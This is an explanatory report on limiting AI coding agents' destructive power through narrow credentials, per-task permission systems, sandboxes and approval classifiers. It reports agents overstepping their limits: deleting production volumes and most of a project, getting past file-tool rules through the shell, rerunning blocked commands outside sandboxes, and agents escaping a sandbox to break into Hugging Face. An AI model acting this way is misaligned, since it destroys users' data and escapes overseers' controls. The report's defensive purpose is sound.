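Route 53 is Amazon's service for domain records, which browsers use to find websites. The two actions list and change those records, and the `Resource` line limits both to the records of one domain. AWS refuses any request that no policy allows, so the policy doesn't have to mention volumes. If an agent used this credential to run `aws ec2 delete-volume`, the command would fail with an `UnauthorizedOperation` error.

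The agent could still make the company's website unreachable with one wrong request, because `ChangeResourceRecordSets` covers creating, replacing and deleting domain records. AWS lets the administrator add conditions that allow only certain kinds of change, or only certain record names. A condition that permits only creation would suit an agent that sets up test addresses. If the condition also permitted replacement, the agent could overwrite the record for the live shop unless the policy restricted the names as well.

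### Railway's tokens before and after April 2026

PocketOS could not have written such a policy on Railway. Before the deletion, Railway's *Public API Reference* listed three kinds of token. A personal token was valid for everything in the customer's account, a team token for everything belonging to one team, and a project token for a single environment of one project. None of them limited which operations a token could perform within its scope. A project token would have protected PocketOS's other projects and environments, but not its production volumes.

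By April 2026, Railway also supported OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant selected rights to an application through a consent screen. Railway intended it for companies whose software acts on behalf of Railway customers, not for a script that changes domains.

After the incident, Railway mainly changed how deletion works. Its *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026), dated 1 May, announces that volumes deleted through the API now stay recoverable for 48 hours, as those deleted on the website already did. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays deleting their backups too, and promises a review of the screen where customers create tokens.

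The tokens have changed little. Railway's *Public API* still divides them by account, workspace (the new name for a team) and environment, and customers can't choose which operations a token allows. It now explains more clearly, in a table, what each type can access, and it warns customers not to share an account token with anyone. Customers can hide projects from some members, but Railway's *Access groups* notes that this doesn't change what workspace tokens can access.

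Railway now offers finer control through OAuth. Its guide for agents lists three levels of access (viewer, member and admin) for both workspaces and projects. Access tokens expire after an hour. According to Railway's *Scopes and user consent*, the user chooses which projects to share, and the application never gets more access than the user has.

Agents can use OAuth through Railway's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The user logs in through a browser, so no token file is needed, and the agent gets a fixed set of tools. The agent can still do anything those tools allow, so Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it impossible for an agent "to go rogue" is too strong.

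Railway recommends its command-line program for agents that work in the user's terminal. Logging in to the program saves a session on the user's machine, presumably with the user's own rights. This is convenient, but it goes against two of the precautions above, because the agent has no identity of its own and may be able to read the stored credential.

In a forum thread that mariocodesforfun started about read-only access, another user asked for a read-only token for working with agents. Someone replied that a token should inherit the access of the user who creates it. If so, a company could invite a separate account for its agent, give that account a limited role and create the token from it. The company should test the token's limits on a disposable project before relying on them.

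The test has to check the whole response, because Railway returns status 200, which normally means success, even when it refuses a request for lack of rights. The refusal appears only in the body, as "Not Authorized" with the code `INTERNAL_SERVER_ERROR`. A script that checks only the status would report that the deletion had worked. An agent might mistake the refusal for a temporary fault and look for another way to get access. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites a benchmark, ToolPrivBench, in which models often chose a more powerful tool than they needed, and did so more often after temporary failures. A company that issues a narrow token should therefore remove the broad one from the machine.

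### Can anyone write the minimum in advance?

All this advice depends on someone knowing in advance what the agent will need. Christodorescu and colleagues object that an agent's needs change with every task. In their example, a user tells an agent to comment on issue 745 in a project's bug tracker that the work is finished. The agent needs to open that page and write in its comment box, but needs no other access to the user's account. Nobody could have written a rule allowing only those actions before the user gave the instruction.

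Then the user asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent no longer needs to write anything, so its rights should shrink. But its input now includes text from the page, which an attacker may have written. A model that chooses the new rights based on that input might follow the attacker's instructions. The agent could discard everything it has read and start again, but it would lose useful information.

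Even a known task may have no single minimum set of rights. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) disputes the usual assumption that there is one. Suppose Ana's agent has to correct the price of tomato seeds. It could do this with the right to edit the price table or the right to run the nightly import, which reloads prices and stock levels from a file. Neither right includes the other, so the principle of least privilege doesn't determine which to grant. Ranking rights by severity may not determine it either. The paper finds that Microsoft's own scale gives the same level to a grant that reaches 355 endpoints (addresses where software can request an operation) and one that reaches 11.

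A company can rule out some permissions without knowing the exact minimum a task requires, although the objection is right about that minimum. Repairing an order page never requires deleting the production backups, however the user phrases the request. An administrator can set this upper limit once, through the agent's credentials, and decide on finer permissions later.

How much such a limit achieves depends on how varied the agent's work is. Noyan tested this with 600 office tasks from an invented company with six departments. Each of 15 permissions counted for one to three points, depending on its risk. Limiting permissions by department removed 27.9% of the points that an agent with every permission would have. Choosing permissions for each task as well raised this to 84.4%. Much of the excess therefore came from permissions that the department needed for some tasks but not for the one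 at hand.

### Granting rights for each task or step

Several research systems try to choose those rights automatically, which involves more than deciding which tools to allow. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels of control. For a deletion tool, these are whether the agent sees the tool, whether the current step requires it, which file or record it may delete, how much data the tool returns to the model, and whether a helper agent gets the same right.

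Noyan's system chooses an agent's permissions before the agent starts. A small language model, trained on 500 example tasks, uses the task description to predict which of the 15 permissions the task requires. The confidence threshold is higher for dangerous permissions than for harmless ones. A permission takes effect only if the department's limits also allow it and no company rule forbids the combination of permissions. The company therefore has to set the limits and label the examples, but it doesn't have to write a policy for each task.

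On 100 new tasks, the classifier withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% and granted at least one unnecessary permission in 23%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, withheld a necessary permission in 11% but granted an unnecessary one in 42%. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system must withhold a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and reach a precision of at least 0.90, meaning that at least 90% of the permissions it grants are necessary. None of the 12 settings he reports for the two models met both conditions. The 84.4% figure is also inflated because it counts the removal of permissions that the task needed.

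**Progent: a policy that changes during the task.** Often the task description doesn't contain enough information to choose. If Ana writes "delete the files listed in `cleanup.txt`", nobody can name the files until the agent has opened the list. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let the policy grow and shrink as the agent works:

1. A language model reads Ana's request and writes the first policy, which allows the agent to read `cleanup.txt` and nothing else.
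2. The agent reads the file, which names three old images. The model proposes a new policy that also allows the deletion of those three paths.
3. A solver, a program that settles logical questions by calculation, compares the two policies. The new one allows more, so it takes effect only after approval.
4. If the agent then tries to delete a fourth file, no rule matches and Progent blocks the call.

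A policy change that only narrows the agent's access takes effect at once. A change that expands it needs approval, either from a person or through a setting that accepts or refuses every expansion. In one benchmark, only 6% of policy changes required approval. The solver that checks each change is deterministic, so even if an attacker's text misleads the model that writes the policy, the agent can't gain rights without approval.

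This guarantee applies only from the second policy onward. Nobody has to approve the first, and a vague request such as "tidy up the server" could lead the model to allow far too much. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) finds two weaknesses in an earlier version of Progent: people make mistakes when writing policies by hand, and harmful text in a tool's output could cause an update that loosens the rules. The solver addresses the second weakness if the approver reads the requests.

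*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) describes risk-aware gating, which limits the tools an agent can see at each step. Developers specify in advance the facts each tool needs, the facts it produces, its risk, and any authorisation it requires. For example, `delete_file` is high-risk and stays hidden until the system has recorded `deletion_approved`.

The system plans a route to the goal and shows the agent only the tools for the next step. It chooses the route with the lowest score:

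score = number of steps + λ × sum of the risk penalties

Each step in a route adds 1 to its score, plus the tool's risk penalty multiplied by λ, a number the operator sets. The penalty is 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for a medium-risk tool and 4 for a high-risk tool. A one-step deletion therefore scores 1 + 4λ, and a route through four low-risk tools scores 4. The system picks the route with the lower score. With λ = 2, the deletion scores 9, so the system takes the longer route. With λ = 0.5, the deletion scores 3, so the system picks it, then hides the tool because nobody has authorised it, and the task can fail. In the tests, the system completed 100% of tasks at λ = 2 and 89% at λ = 0.5.

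The protection depends on where the authorisation comes from. When Iyer and Suresh Babu let attackers forge it, attacks succeeded as often as with an older filter that ignores risk. In their benchmark, reading the file establishes `deletion_approved`. They require approval to be based on verified data or an explicit user action, never on the file's text. But an agent that confuses two folders could follow the same steps with the wrong file. They acknowledge that gating does not prevent misuse of a tool after authorisation.

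*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a system that restricts an agent without having to predict what its task needs. SEAgent uses mandatory access control, which means that a central program enforces rules the agent cannot change. Each tool has fixed labels, such as whether it reads or writes, how sensitive the operation is and whether its output is trustworthy. SEAgent also records which tools have passed information to the agent. One rule stops the agent from making moderately or highly sensitive changes after it reads unverified outside content. For example, if a text message contains an instruction to uninstall an app, the agent can read the message but can't carry out the instruction.

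Ji and colleagues wrote four such rules for their tests. A language model assigned the labels, and people corrected them. The system wrongly blocked only two tasks, both because the agent had consulted Wikipedia, labelled unverified, before recording health data or booking an appointment.

| System | Who writes the rules | Successful attacks, without and with the system | Effect on ordinary tasks |
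|---|---|---|---|
| Noyan's classifier | Company sets limits, trained model chooses within them | Not tested | 21% of tasks lacked a necessary right |
| Progent | Language model, with approval for expansions | 39.9% and 1.0% (AgentDojo); 70.3% and 3.9% (ASB) | Usefulness "maintained", according to Shi and colleagues |
| Risk-aware gating | Developers describe and label each tool | 25% and 0%, on each of seven models | All completed at λ = 2, 89% at λ = 0.5 |
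| SEAgent | Developers write rules, language model and people label tools | 39.1% and 0% (AgentDojo) | Correct tool calls fell from 73.0% to 68.3% in one test |

AgentDojo and ASB (Agent Security Bench) are sets of tasks in which attackers plant instructions in what the agent reads. The rows are not a ranking. The 25% for gating is the rate with the older filter. It reflects the design of Iyer and Suresh Babu's test, in which 20 of the 80 tasks contained a dangerous shortcut. SEAgent's loss of accuracy was measured in a test with its memory component switched on. In another version of the same test, it did slightly better than the unprotected agent on some tasks and worse on others.

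Most of these numbers are weak evidence about accidental deletion. The attack tests measure whether a system stops an outsider's instructions, while the lost databases and folders described earlier mostly followed ordinary requests from the agent's own user. Ji and colleagues state their assumption that an agent oversteps only when an attacker prompts it. SEAgent also allows any action that no rule covers, which is the reverse of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. With the four rules from the tests, it would probably have allowed the PocketOS deletion, since the agent acted on an error message and a token from the user's own machine. Progent blocks any action its policy does not mention, so it is more likely to stop an accidental deletion.

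All these systems are harder to apply to an agent with a shell. They work best when each tool does one thing, such as `delete_file` or `send_email`. Hiding `delete_file` achieves nothing if a programming agent can type `rm` in its shell or send a deletion request with `curl`. Progent can restrict the text of a shell command, but a differently worded command can easily get past such a check, as with the filters in Codex and OpenCode. For these agents, a narrow credential enforced by the server is the more dependable limit, because the server rejects the deletion however the agent words it.

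There is also no agreed way to compare the systems. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that tests should measure wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users, as well as blocked attacks. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that an estimate of what a task needs can be too narrow or too broad, and a test that counts only blocked attacks misses estimates that are too narrow.

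### Official and professional guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists least privilege as control AC-6 in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. The control covers both users and processes that act on their behalf, so its wording fits an AI agent, although NIST wrote it for ordinary software. US federal agencies must apply it to systems they rate as moderate or high impact. Private companies can choose whether to follow it, unless a contract or their sector's rules require it.

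NIST's 2020 guide to "zero trust" networks recommends treating every user and device as untrusted until it proves its right to access a particular resource. Noyan observes that this approach doesn't describe the threats specific to AI agents.

In 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency gave similar advice in guidelines for secure AI development, which they published with partners in other countries. The guidelines recommend restricting what an AI component can do if it can trigger actions such as changing files. They are voluntary and let developers decide which restrictions are appropriate.

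The most specific advice comes from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common software security risks. Its 2025 list for language-model applications includes "excessive agency", meaning that a system has more functions, permissions or independence than it needs. OWASP's list for agentic applications, published in December 2025, recommends "least agency", which extends least privilege to limit how much an agent may do without asking, as well as what it can access. For example, a company could let an agent delete staging data but require a person to confirm each deletion. Both lists are voluntary, and neither specifies exactly which rights a particular agent should have.

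## Confining the shell and the files it can change

Narrow credentials protect databases and cloud services, whose servers check every request. They don't protect the files on Ana's laptop, where each command runs with her account's rights. The harness or the operating system must limit access to those files.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes three kinds of limits on an agent's shell and file access: rules on the harness's own file tools, filters on the text of shell commands, and sandboxes that the operating system enforces while commands run. At least one of these limits failed in 147 of the paper's 290 reports.

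### Rules on file tools

Most harnesses have built-in tools for reading, editing and searching files. The harness carries out these operations itself, so it can check the path before it allows the call, refuses it or asks the user. For example, Ana could let the agent edit anything in `/home/ana/shop` except `.env`.

Such a rule covers only the harness's own tools. A shell command starts a separate program, which opens files without going through the harness. In 77 of the reports, the shell let the agent bypass the tool rules. Some agents could not read a file with the reading tool, so they printed it with a shell command. Removing the shell, as Gemini CLI's Plan mode does, closes this gap, but most programming work needs a shell.

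The code that enforces the rules can also be faulty. Zhang and colleagues collected 446 published security advisories about OpenClaw's source code. They warn that a permission check may run only after the action it should have stopped, and that a harness may look up a tool's path outside the sandbox.

### Filters on command text

A filter compares a command with a list of patterns before the harness runs it. In Codex, for instance, a rule can allow every command that begins with `git status`. Other rules block a command or make the harness ask the user before running it.

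A filter is weak because a command's effect depends not only on its text but also on the current folder, the values of variables, the contents of files and where links lead. Ana's `cd build; rm -rf *` is harmless if `build` exists but deletes her source code if it doesn't. Programmers often use `make clean` to remove build files, but the command does whatever the project's `Makefile` lists under "clean", which may include running other scripts.

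Different commands can also have the same effect, which is how the Python script gets past a rule against `rm`. A more sophisticated filter cannot reliably determine a command's effect in advance either, because Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no program can correctly predict what every other program will do.

Zhong and colleagues found 52 reports in which filters missed a command's real effect. They also tested agents on 11 tasks in which a routine command, such as a style check or a build, secretly destroyed files. With their normal protections, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot each let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. Gemini CLI let it happen in nine and failed to run the command in the other two.

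Filters still catch some obvious mistakes with very little overhead. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of 11 harnesses. One, Hermes, blocks 12 kinds of catastrophic command, such as erasing a whole disk, even in bypass mode (when the agent acts without approval prompts). This would stop a mistyped deletion command, but not a deletion inside a harmless-looking script.

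### Sandboxes enforced by the operating system

A sandbox limits what a program can do while it runs, however the agent worded the command. Linux offers several sandboxing methods, which isolate the program from the rest of the computer to different degrees.

**Landlock** is a feature of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. A process gives the kernel a list of the files and folders it may use, and the kernel blocks access to all others. The restrictions also apply to any program the process starts. *Sandlock* (2026) uses Landlock for fixed rules on files and network ports. A separate supervisor makes the decisions that depend on the running program.

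Bubblewrap runs a command with a separate view of the file system. Whoever configures it chooses which folders appear in that view and which of them are read-only. A folder left out has no path inside the sandbox, so the command can't open it. Bubblewrap can also block the command's network access.

**A container**, such as one made with Docker, has its own set of programs and files, called an image. The user can add folders from the host, the computer running the container. Like Landlock and Bubblewrap, containers use the host's kernel, so a flaw in it may let a program escape.

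**A virtual machine** has its own kernel and simulated hardware. Some agent sandboxes use a microVM, a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly. Prasakis (2026) explains in *SideKernel* that to reach the host, an attacker would have to break out of the program that runs the virtual machine.

| Method | Files within reach | Kernel | When the file rules can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlock | Usual file system, except what the rules forbid | Shared with host | A running process can add restrictions, but loosening them requires a new process |
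| Bubblewrap | Only the folders in its view | Shared with host | At launch |
| Docker container | Its image and any added host folders | Shared with host | At launch, so a change means recreating the container |
| Virtual machine | Its own disk and any shared host folders | Separate | Usually at launch, though some products can copy in files later |

A harness can work around fixed rules by starting a new sandbox for each command. In Claude Code, a change to the list of writable folders applies from the next command. On macOS, Codex and Claude Code use Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandbox. On Windows, Codex has a sandbox, but Claude Code runs commands without one unless the user installs a Linux environment.

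For preventing accidental deletion, the choice of writable folders usually matters more than the sandboxing method. Prasakis's own product, SideKernel, runs the agent in a microVM but lets it write to the current project folder, and he accepts the risk that it may destroy anything there. A simple Bubblewrap sandbox containing only a copy of the project would protect the original better.

A stronger boundary matters more if an agent might look for flaws in the sandbox. Prasakis cites the agents at OpenAI that escaped a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by finding and exploiting a chain of vulnerabilities. But *Sandlock* notes that stronger boundaries, such as containers and microVMs, require the user to manage images and have a startup time that becomes noticeable when an agent runs many short commands.

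The sandbox must also enclose every tool that can change files. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* contrasts IronClaw, which sandboxes only the tools it calls directly, with NemoClaw, which sandboxes the whole agent. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, so Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* calls it insufficient for fully unattended work and recommends sandboxing the whole harness.

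### Six harnesses compared

Zhong and colleagues compared the protections in six harnesses in spring 2026:

| Harness | File tools inside the project | File tools outside the project | Default filter rules | Shell sandbox | Method on Linux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask before writing | Ask | About 150 | Off unless switched on | Bubblewrap |
| Codex | Allow | Ask before reading, block writing | 120 | On, with reruns outside it | Landlock |
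| OpenCode | Allow | Ask | 10 | None | None |
| Gemini CLI | Ask before writing | Block | 75 | Off unless switched on | Docker |
| Cursor | Allow | Allow | None | On, with reruns outside it | Landlock |
| Copilot in VS Code | Ask before writing | Block | 122 | Off unless switched on | Bubblewrap |

The number of filter rules is a poor guide to safety. OpenCode has only ten, but Barbaste and colleagues found that it analyses the structure of each command and asks the user before running certain file commands on paths outside the project. This check works only for paths that appear in the command.

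Two rows had changed by July 2026, when Barbaste and colleagues examined newer versions. Codex used Bubblewrap on Linux and kept Landlock only as a fallback for older setups. Gemini CLI could use Bubblewrap and other methods as well as Docker. OpenCode still had no sandbox. Barbaste and colleagues did not examine Cursor or Copilot, so those rows describe the spring versions.

The defaults matter more than these technical changes. OpenAI says Codex normally limits commands to the current workspace and starts with network access off. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox is still off by default. When it is on, commands can change files in the working directory and a temporary folder, but can still read most of the computer, including stored credentials.

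A sandbox can also be missing without the user realising. If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, perhaps because Bubblewrap isn't installed, the harness by default runs commands without it. These settings make Claude Code stop instead, and also prevent the agent from retrying a failed command outside the sandbox:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
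  }
}
```

Anthropic suggests testing the sandbox by asking the agent to create a small file in the home directory, which should fail. The agent has to run the command because commands the user types usually run outside the sandbox.

Pi, another harness in the July study, does not include a sandbox. Its documentation argues that a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". This is a reasonable warning about a sandbox that covers only the shell, but leaving it out exposes all of the user's files to a mistaken command unless the user sets up a container or virtual machine.

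### A sandbox for one coding task

Suppose Ana wants the agent to repair the order page and run the tests without supervision. On a Linux laptop, she could give it a disposable copy of the project in a container:

```bash
git clone --no-hardlinks /home/ana/shop /home/ana/agent-copy

docker network create --internal agent-net

docker run --rm -it --network agent-net \
  --user "$(id -u):$(id -g)" --env HOME=/home/agent \
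  --mount type=bind,source=/home/ana/agent-copy,target=/work \
  --workdir /work shop-agent
```

The first command copies the committed files and their history. Git normally saves space by sharing some history files between a local copy and the original, so damage to a shared file could affect both. The option `--no-hardlinks` prevents this sharing. If `.env` was never committed, the copy doesn't contain it, but Ana should still check the project's history for old passwords.

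The second command creates a network with no route to the internet. The third starts a container from an image called `shop-agent`, which Ana has prepared with the harness, programming tools and an empty home folder. Only the project copy comes from her laptop. The container doesn't include the original project, her home directory, the office drive or her saved logins.

The agent still has to contact its model. Ana can run a small proxy, a program that forwards network requests, in another container connected to both `agent-net` and the internet. It forwards requests only to the model provider and the site from which the project downloads its libraries. The proxy also adds the model provider's key to requests for that provider, so the agent never has the key. SideKernel protects Claude's credentials in a similar way. For the tests, Ana adds a disposable database in a third container.

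| What the agent tries to delete | Result |
|---|---|
| Build files, from the wrong folder | Can delete the copy of the source code, but not the original |
| Home directory | Deletes the container's home folder, not Ana's |
| Ana's documents or the office drive | Fails, because neither is in the container |
| Office price list, through the link in the project | Fails, because the link leads to a missing path |
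| Production database or its backups | Fails, because the agent has no token and no route to the hosting company |
| Code history | Deletes the history in the copy, but not in the original |
| Its own unfinished work | Succeeds, and Ana may have to start the task again |
| Test database | Succeeds, but a script can rebuild it |

A sandbox that excluded the target disk would also stop an agent from reaching files through a Windows junction like the one that led to the loss of 48,000 files.

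When the agent has committed its work, Ana runs this command in her original project:

`git fetch /home/ana/agent-copy main:agent-fix`

This brings the changes in as a separate branch, which Ana can read before merging. She shouldn't run the project's scripts or ordinary Git commands inside the agent's copy from her own account, because the agent may have changed a script or Git's settings there. Anything they start would run outside the container with her rights.

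A container can't protect a developer from a harmful change that she accepts. If an agent writes a database migration that drops the customer table, the test database may lose the table without anyone noticing. The production database will lose it too if the company later runs the same migration there.

*Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes a similar setup in which the sandbox has read-only access to the original project and the agent makes its own copy inside. A person on the host fetches the changes at the end of the day. Read-only access saves a step and protects the original from deletion, but it lets the agent read uncommitted files such as `.env`. For Ana's project, leaving the original out of the sandbox is safer.

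A Git worktree is a less suitable copy because it gives the agent a separate working folder but shares the project's history with the original. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent change that history to commit its work, so a mistaken command could also damage the history.

Other additions can undo the protection. If Ana shares her whole home directory to make one settings file available, the agent will again be able to delete her photographs. If she gives the container access to Docker's control socket, the agent can use it to start another container with access to the whole disk. She should also check that the agent can't connect to databases on the laptop itself, because a Docker network without internet access may still have a route to its host.

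Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs both file and network isolation. Without network limits, an agent can send out any secrets it can read. If it can change certain system files, it may be able to escape the sandbox and its network limits.

### When a sandbox blocks the work

The main objection to strict confinement is that it blocks legitimate work. A task may need files outside the project, network connections, or the graphics processor. Sandboxes that didn't fit the work were a factor in 41 of the 290 reports. Some blocked test suites or builds, while others left project files exposed and the agent deleted them.

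Zhong and colleagues trace this to the broader problem of rigid policies, which they found in 130 reports. As with credentials, nobody can fully predict what a task will need. Loose policies let agents overwrite credential files and discard uncommitted work inside projects, while strict ones led users to remove protections. One Cursor user switched off delete protection so the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

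The researchers also gave the harnesses 112 simple file tasks, some of which involved files outside the project. Gemini CLI completed only 75%, mostly because its own rules blocked the outside files. Codex completed all of them but needed an average of 1.8 tool calls per task, compared with about one for Claude Code. Codex often tried a command inside the sandbox and failed, then asked the user and ran it again outside the sandbox.

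These reruns let the work continue but can remove the sandbox's protection. In the test with 11 destructive commands, Codex's sandbox blocked each command. Codex then asked to run the command outside the sandbox, without showing which files it would delete. A user who had already accepted several harmless reruns could easily accept a destructive one too. After enough of these requests, some users turn off the sandbox.

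The failure leaves signs that a user or manager can look for:

- The harness repeatedly asks to run the same build or test outside the sandbox.
- The list of commands exempt from the sandbox keeps growing. An exemption for a general tool such as Docker covers everything that tool can do.
- A user has approved a command permanently. In Claude Code, a rule that allows a command also approves running it outside the sandbox, so no further question appears.
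- The settings show full access, or a test file appears in a folder that the sandbox should protect.

How often people give up on sandboxes is less clear. Prasakis surveyed 68 people who use coding agents. Of these, 26 used a sandbox, seven had stopped, and 35 had never tried one. Among the 33 who had used one, eight had trouble with network connections, eight disliked having to set up all their tools again, and seven found it hard or slow to share files. He recruited mainly through his own contacts, and a third of respondents worked in security, so he treats the results as informal.

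The survey only partly supports the usability objection. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulty. Of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox, 60% had never considered it, and about a quarter thought the security wasn't worth the effort. For those who had never considered it, turning the sandbox on by default would probably help more than making it easier to use.

A sandbox causes fewer interruptions if someone first runs the project's build and tests inside it, notes what fails, and allows the specific folder or website that each failed step needs. Anthropic recommends giving a tool another writable folder instead of exempting the tool from the sandbox. A tool that only needs to store downloaded libraries can use a cache folder made for the agent. If the agent deletes that folder, the tool only has to download the libraries again.

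OpenAI uses this approach for its own work with Codex. Its settings require a sandbox and allow expected websites, but unfamiliar ones need approval. The settings also make the whole `~/development` folder writable, which avoids many blocked commands but lets an agent working on one project delete all the others there. Ana's disposable copy gives the agent fewer files to change, though she has to fetch the results afterwards.

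A complete container or virtual machine can also cause less friction than a tight sandbox on the host computer, because the agent can install programs and change system settings inside it without affecting the host. Prasakis tested five such products on 23 features related to the problems in his survey. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel each passed 19, and the other three passed 12. Prasakis designed both SideKernel and the tests, which checked whether features existed, not whether people found them easy to use.

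If a task needs access that the sandbox can't safely give, a person can run that step outside the sandbox and give the agent the result. For local files, another option is a file system that holds changes until the user accepts them.

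## Who approves a destructive command

Narrow credentials and a sandbox prevent many deletions, but an agent that clears old records or rebuilds a staging database still has to delete data. Before such a command runs, the harness can require approval from the user, a second model, both, or neither. These arrangements differ greatly in how many dangerous commands they stop.

### Approval by the user

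*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found a failure of user review in 105 reports. In 80 of them, actions went ahead automatically, for example because the user had turned on bypass mode. In 31, a prompt appeared but didn't show what the command would do. Some reports involve both problems.

Frequent prompts and unclear prompts make each other worse. A session can produce hundreds of prompts, and people who answer that many tend to stop reading them, which is called approval fatigue. Reading a prompt also helps little if it shows only a command. In one example from the paper, a user asks Codex to replace a single word in a file outside the project. Codex asks for permission to run a long chain of commands, and the user picks "Yes, and don't ask again for `sed -i`". Because `sed -i` edits files in place, that answer permits much more than changing one word in one file. Short commands can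 be just as unclear. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever the script contains.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But many users turn off some or all permission prompts. Of all users, 62% have either used bypass mode or told the harness to stop asking about a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. Users reject larger decisions more often. They turn down 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, though perhaps often because the plan is poor rather than dangerous.

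Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to measure how often people notice a dangerous command. The testers worked in a prepared test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier, a second model that decides whether an action may run in Claude Code's auto mode.

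| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic published the figures 143, 937, 800 and 6, and the other numbers can be found by subtraction. The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands, while the classifier blocked 89%.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Fatigue is the most likely explanation for the drop, but the later group may also include more people who click through prompts quickly, since they would reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

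The study has other limits. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the results to support making auto mode the default. The testers had no files of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than usual, although knowing about the evaluation may have had the opposite effect. The commands were clearly dangerous, unlike the one that emptied the Supabase database. A reviewer that refused every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked in this study.

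Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each for harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Harm as serious as deleting rows from a production database appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic advises them to review important production changes themselves, so the manual sessions may include more of the riskiest work.

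### How auto mode reviews a command

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, began making it the default in August, and later extended the default to all subscription plans. Anthropic's documentation describes how Claude Code decides on each action:

1. The harness applies the user's permission rules. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and an allow rule lets the action run. Auto mode suspends very broad allow rules, such as one for every Python command, because they would let almost anything skip the review.
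2. Reading files and editing files in the working directory usually need no review. Edits to a few protected locations, such as `.git`, do.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands. It receives the user's messages, the project's `CLAUDE.md` file and the agent's earlier tool calls, apart from simple lookups. The harness removes the agent's own explanations and the output of its tools.
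4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can try another way.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the harness goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier decides in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, a second check reasons in writing about the same information and makes the final decision.

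The harness removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward approval. It also removes tool output to keep out instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page. But the classifier may then lack facts it needs. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent picks job `abc123`, the classifier can't tell whether that name came from a real list. Anthropic has since filled one such gap. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, the harness runs `git status` and reports to the classifier whether there is any.

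By default, the classifier blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, mass deletion in cloud storage, and production migrations. It also blocks a command such as `rm -rf "$DIR"` if nothing in the conversation shows what `$DIR` contains. The user can lift most of these blocks, but only with a message that names the action and its target. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force push, which overwrites the history stored on a server, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. An approval normally covers one action.

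Some deletions skip the classifier and go to the user. If Claude Code recognises an `rm` command aimed at the home directory, the working directory or the root of the disk, it shows a prompt in the terminal with a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, it refuses the command, which is a sensible default for an unattended session. Anthropic warns that the check can miss some commands.

### How often the classifier is wrong

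Anthropic published error rates for auto mode in March 2026:

| Test | Error | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Wrongly allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Wrongly allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check makes auto mode practical because it reduces the number of ordinary actions wrongly blocked from 850 to 40 in every 10,000, but it also lets more dangerous actions through.

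The 17% figure is the most relevant to accidental deletion, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample contains only actions that employees refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, it took a user's request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) as consent to a force push. GPT-5.6 Sol made a similar mistake about consent when it substituted other virtual machines. Anthropic concludes that auto mode is a large improvement on bypass mode but does not replace careful human review of important systems.

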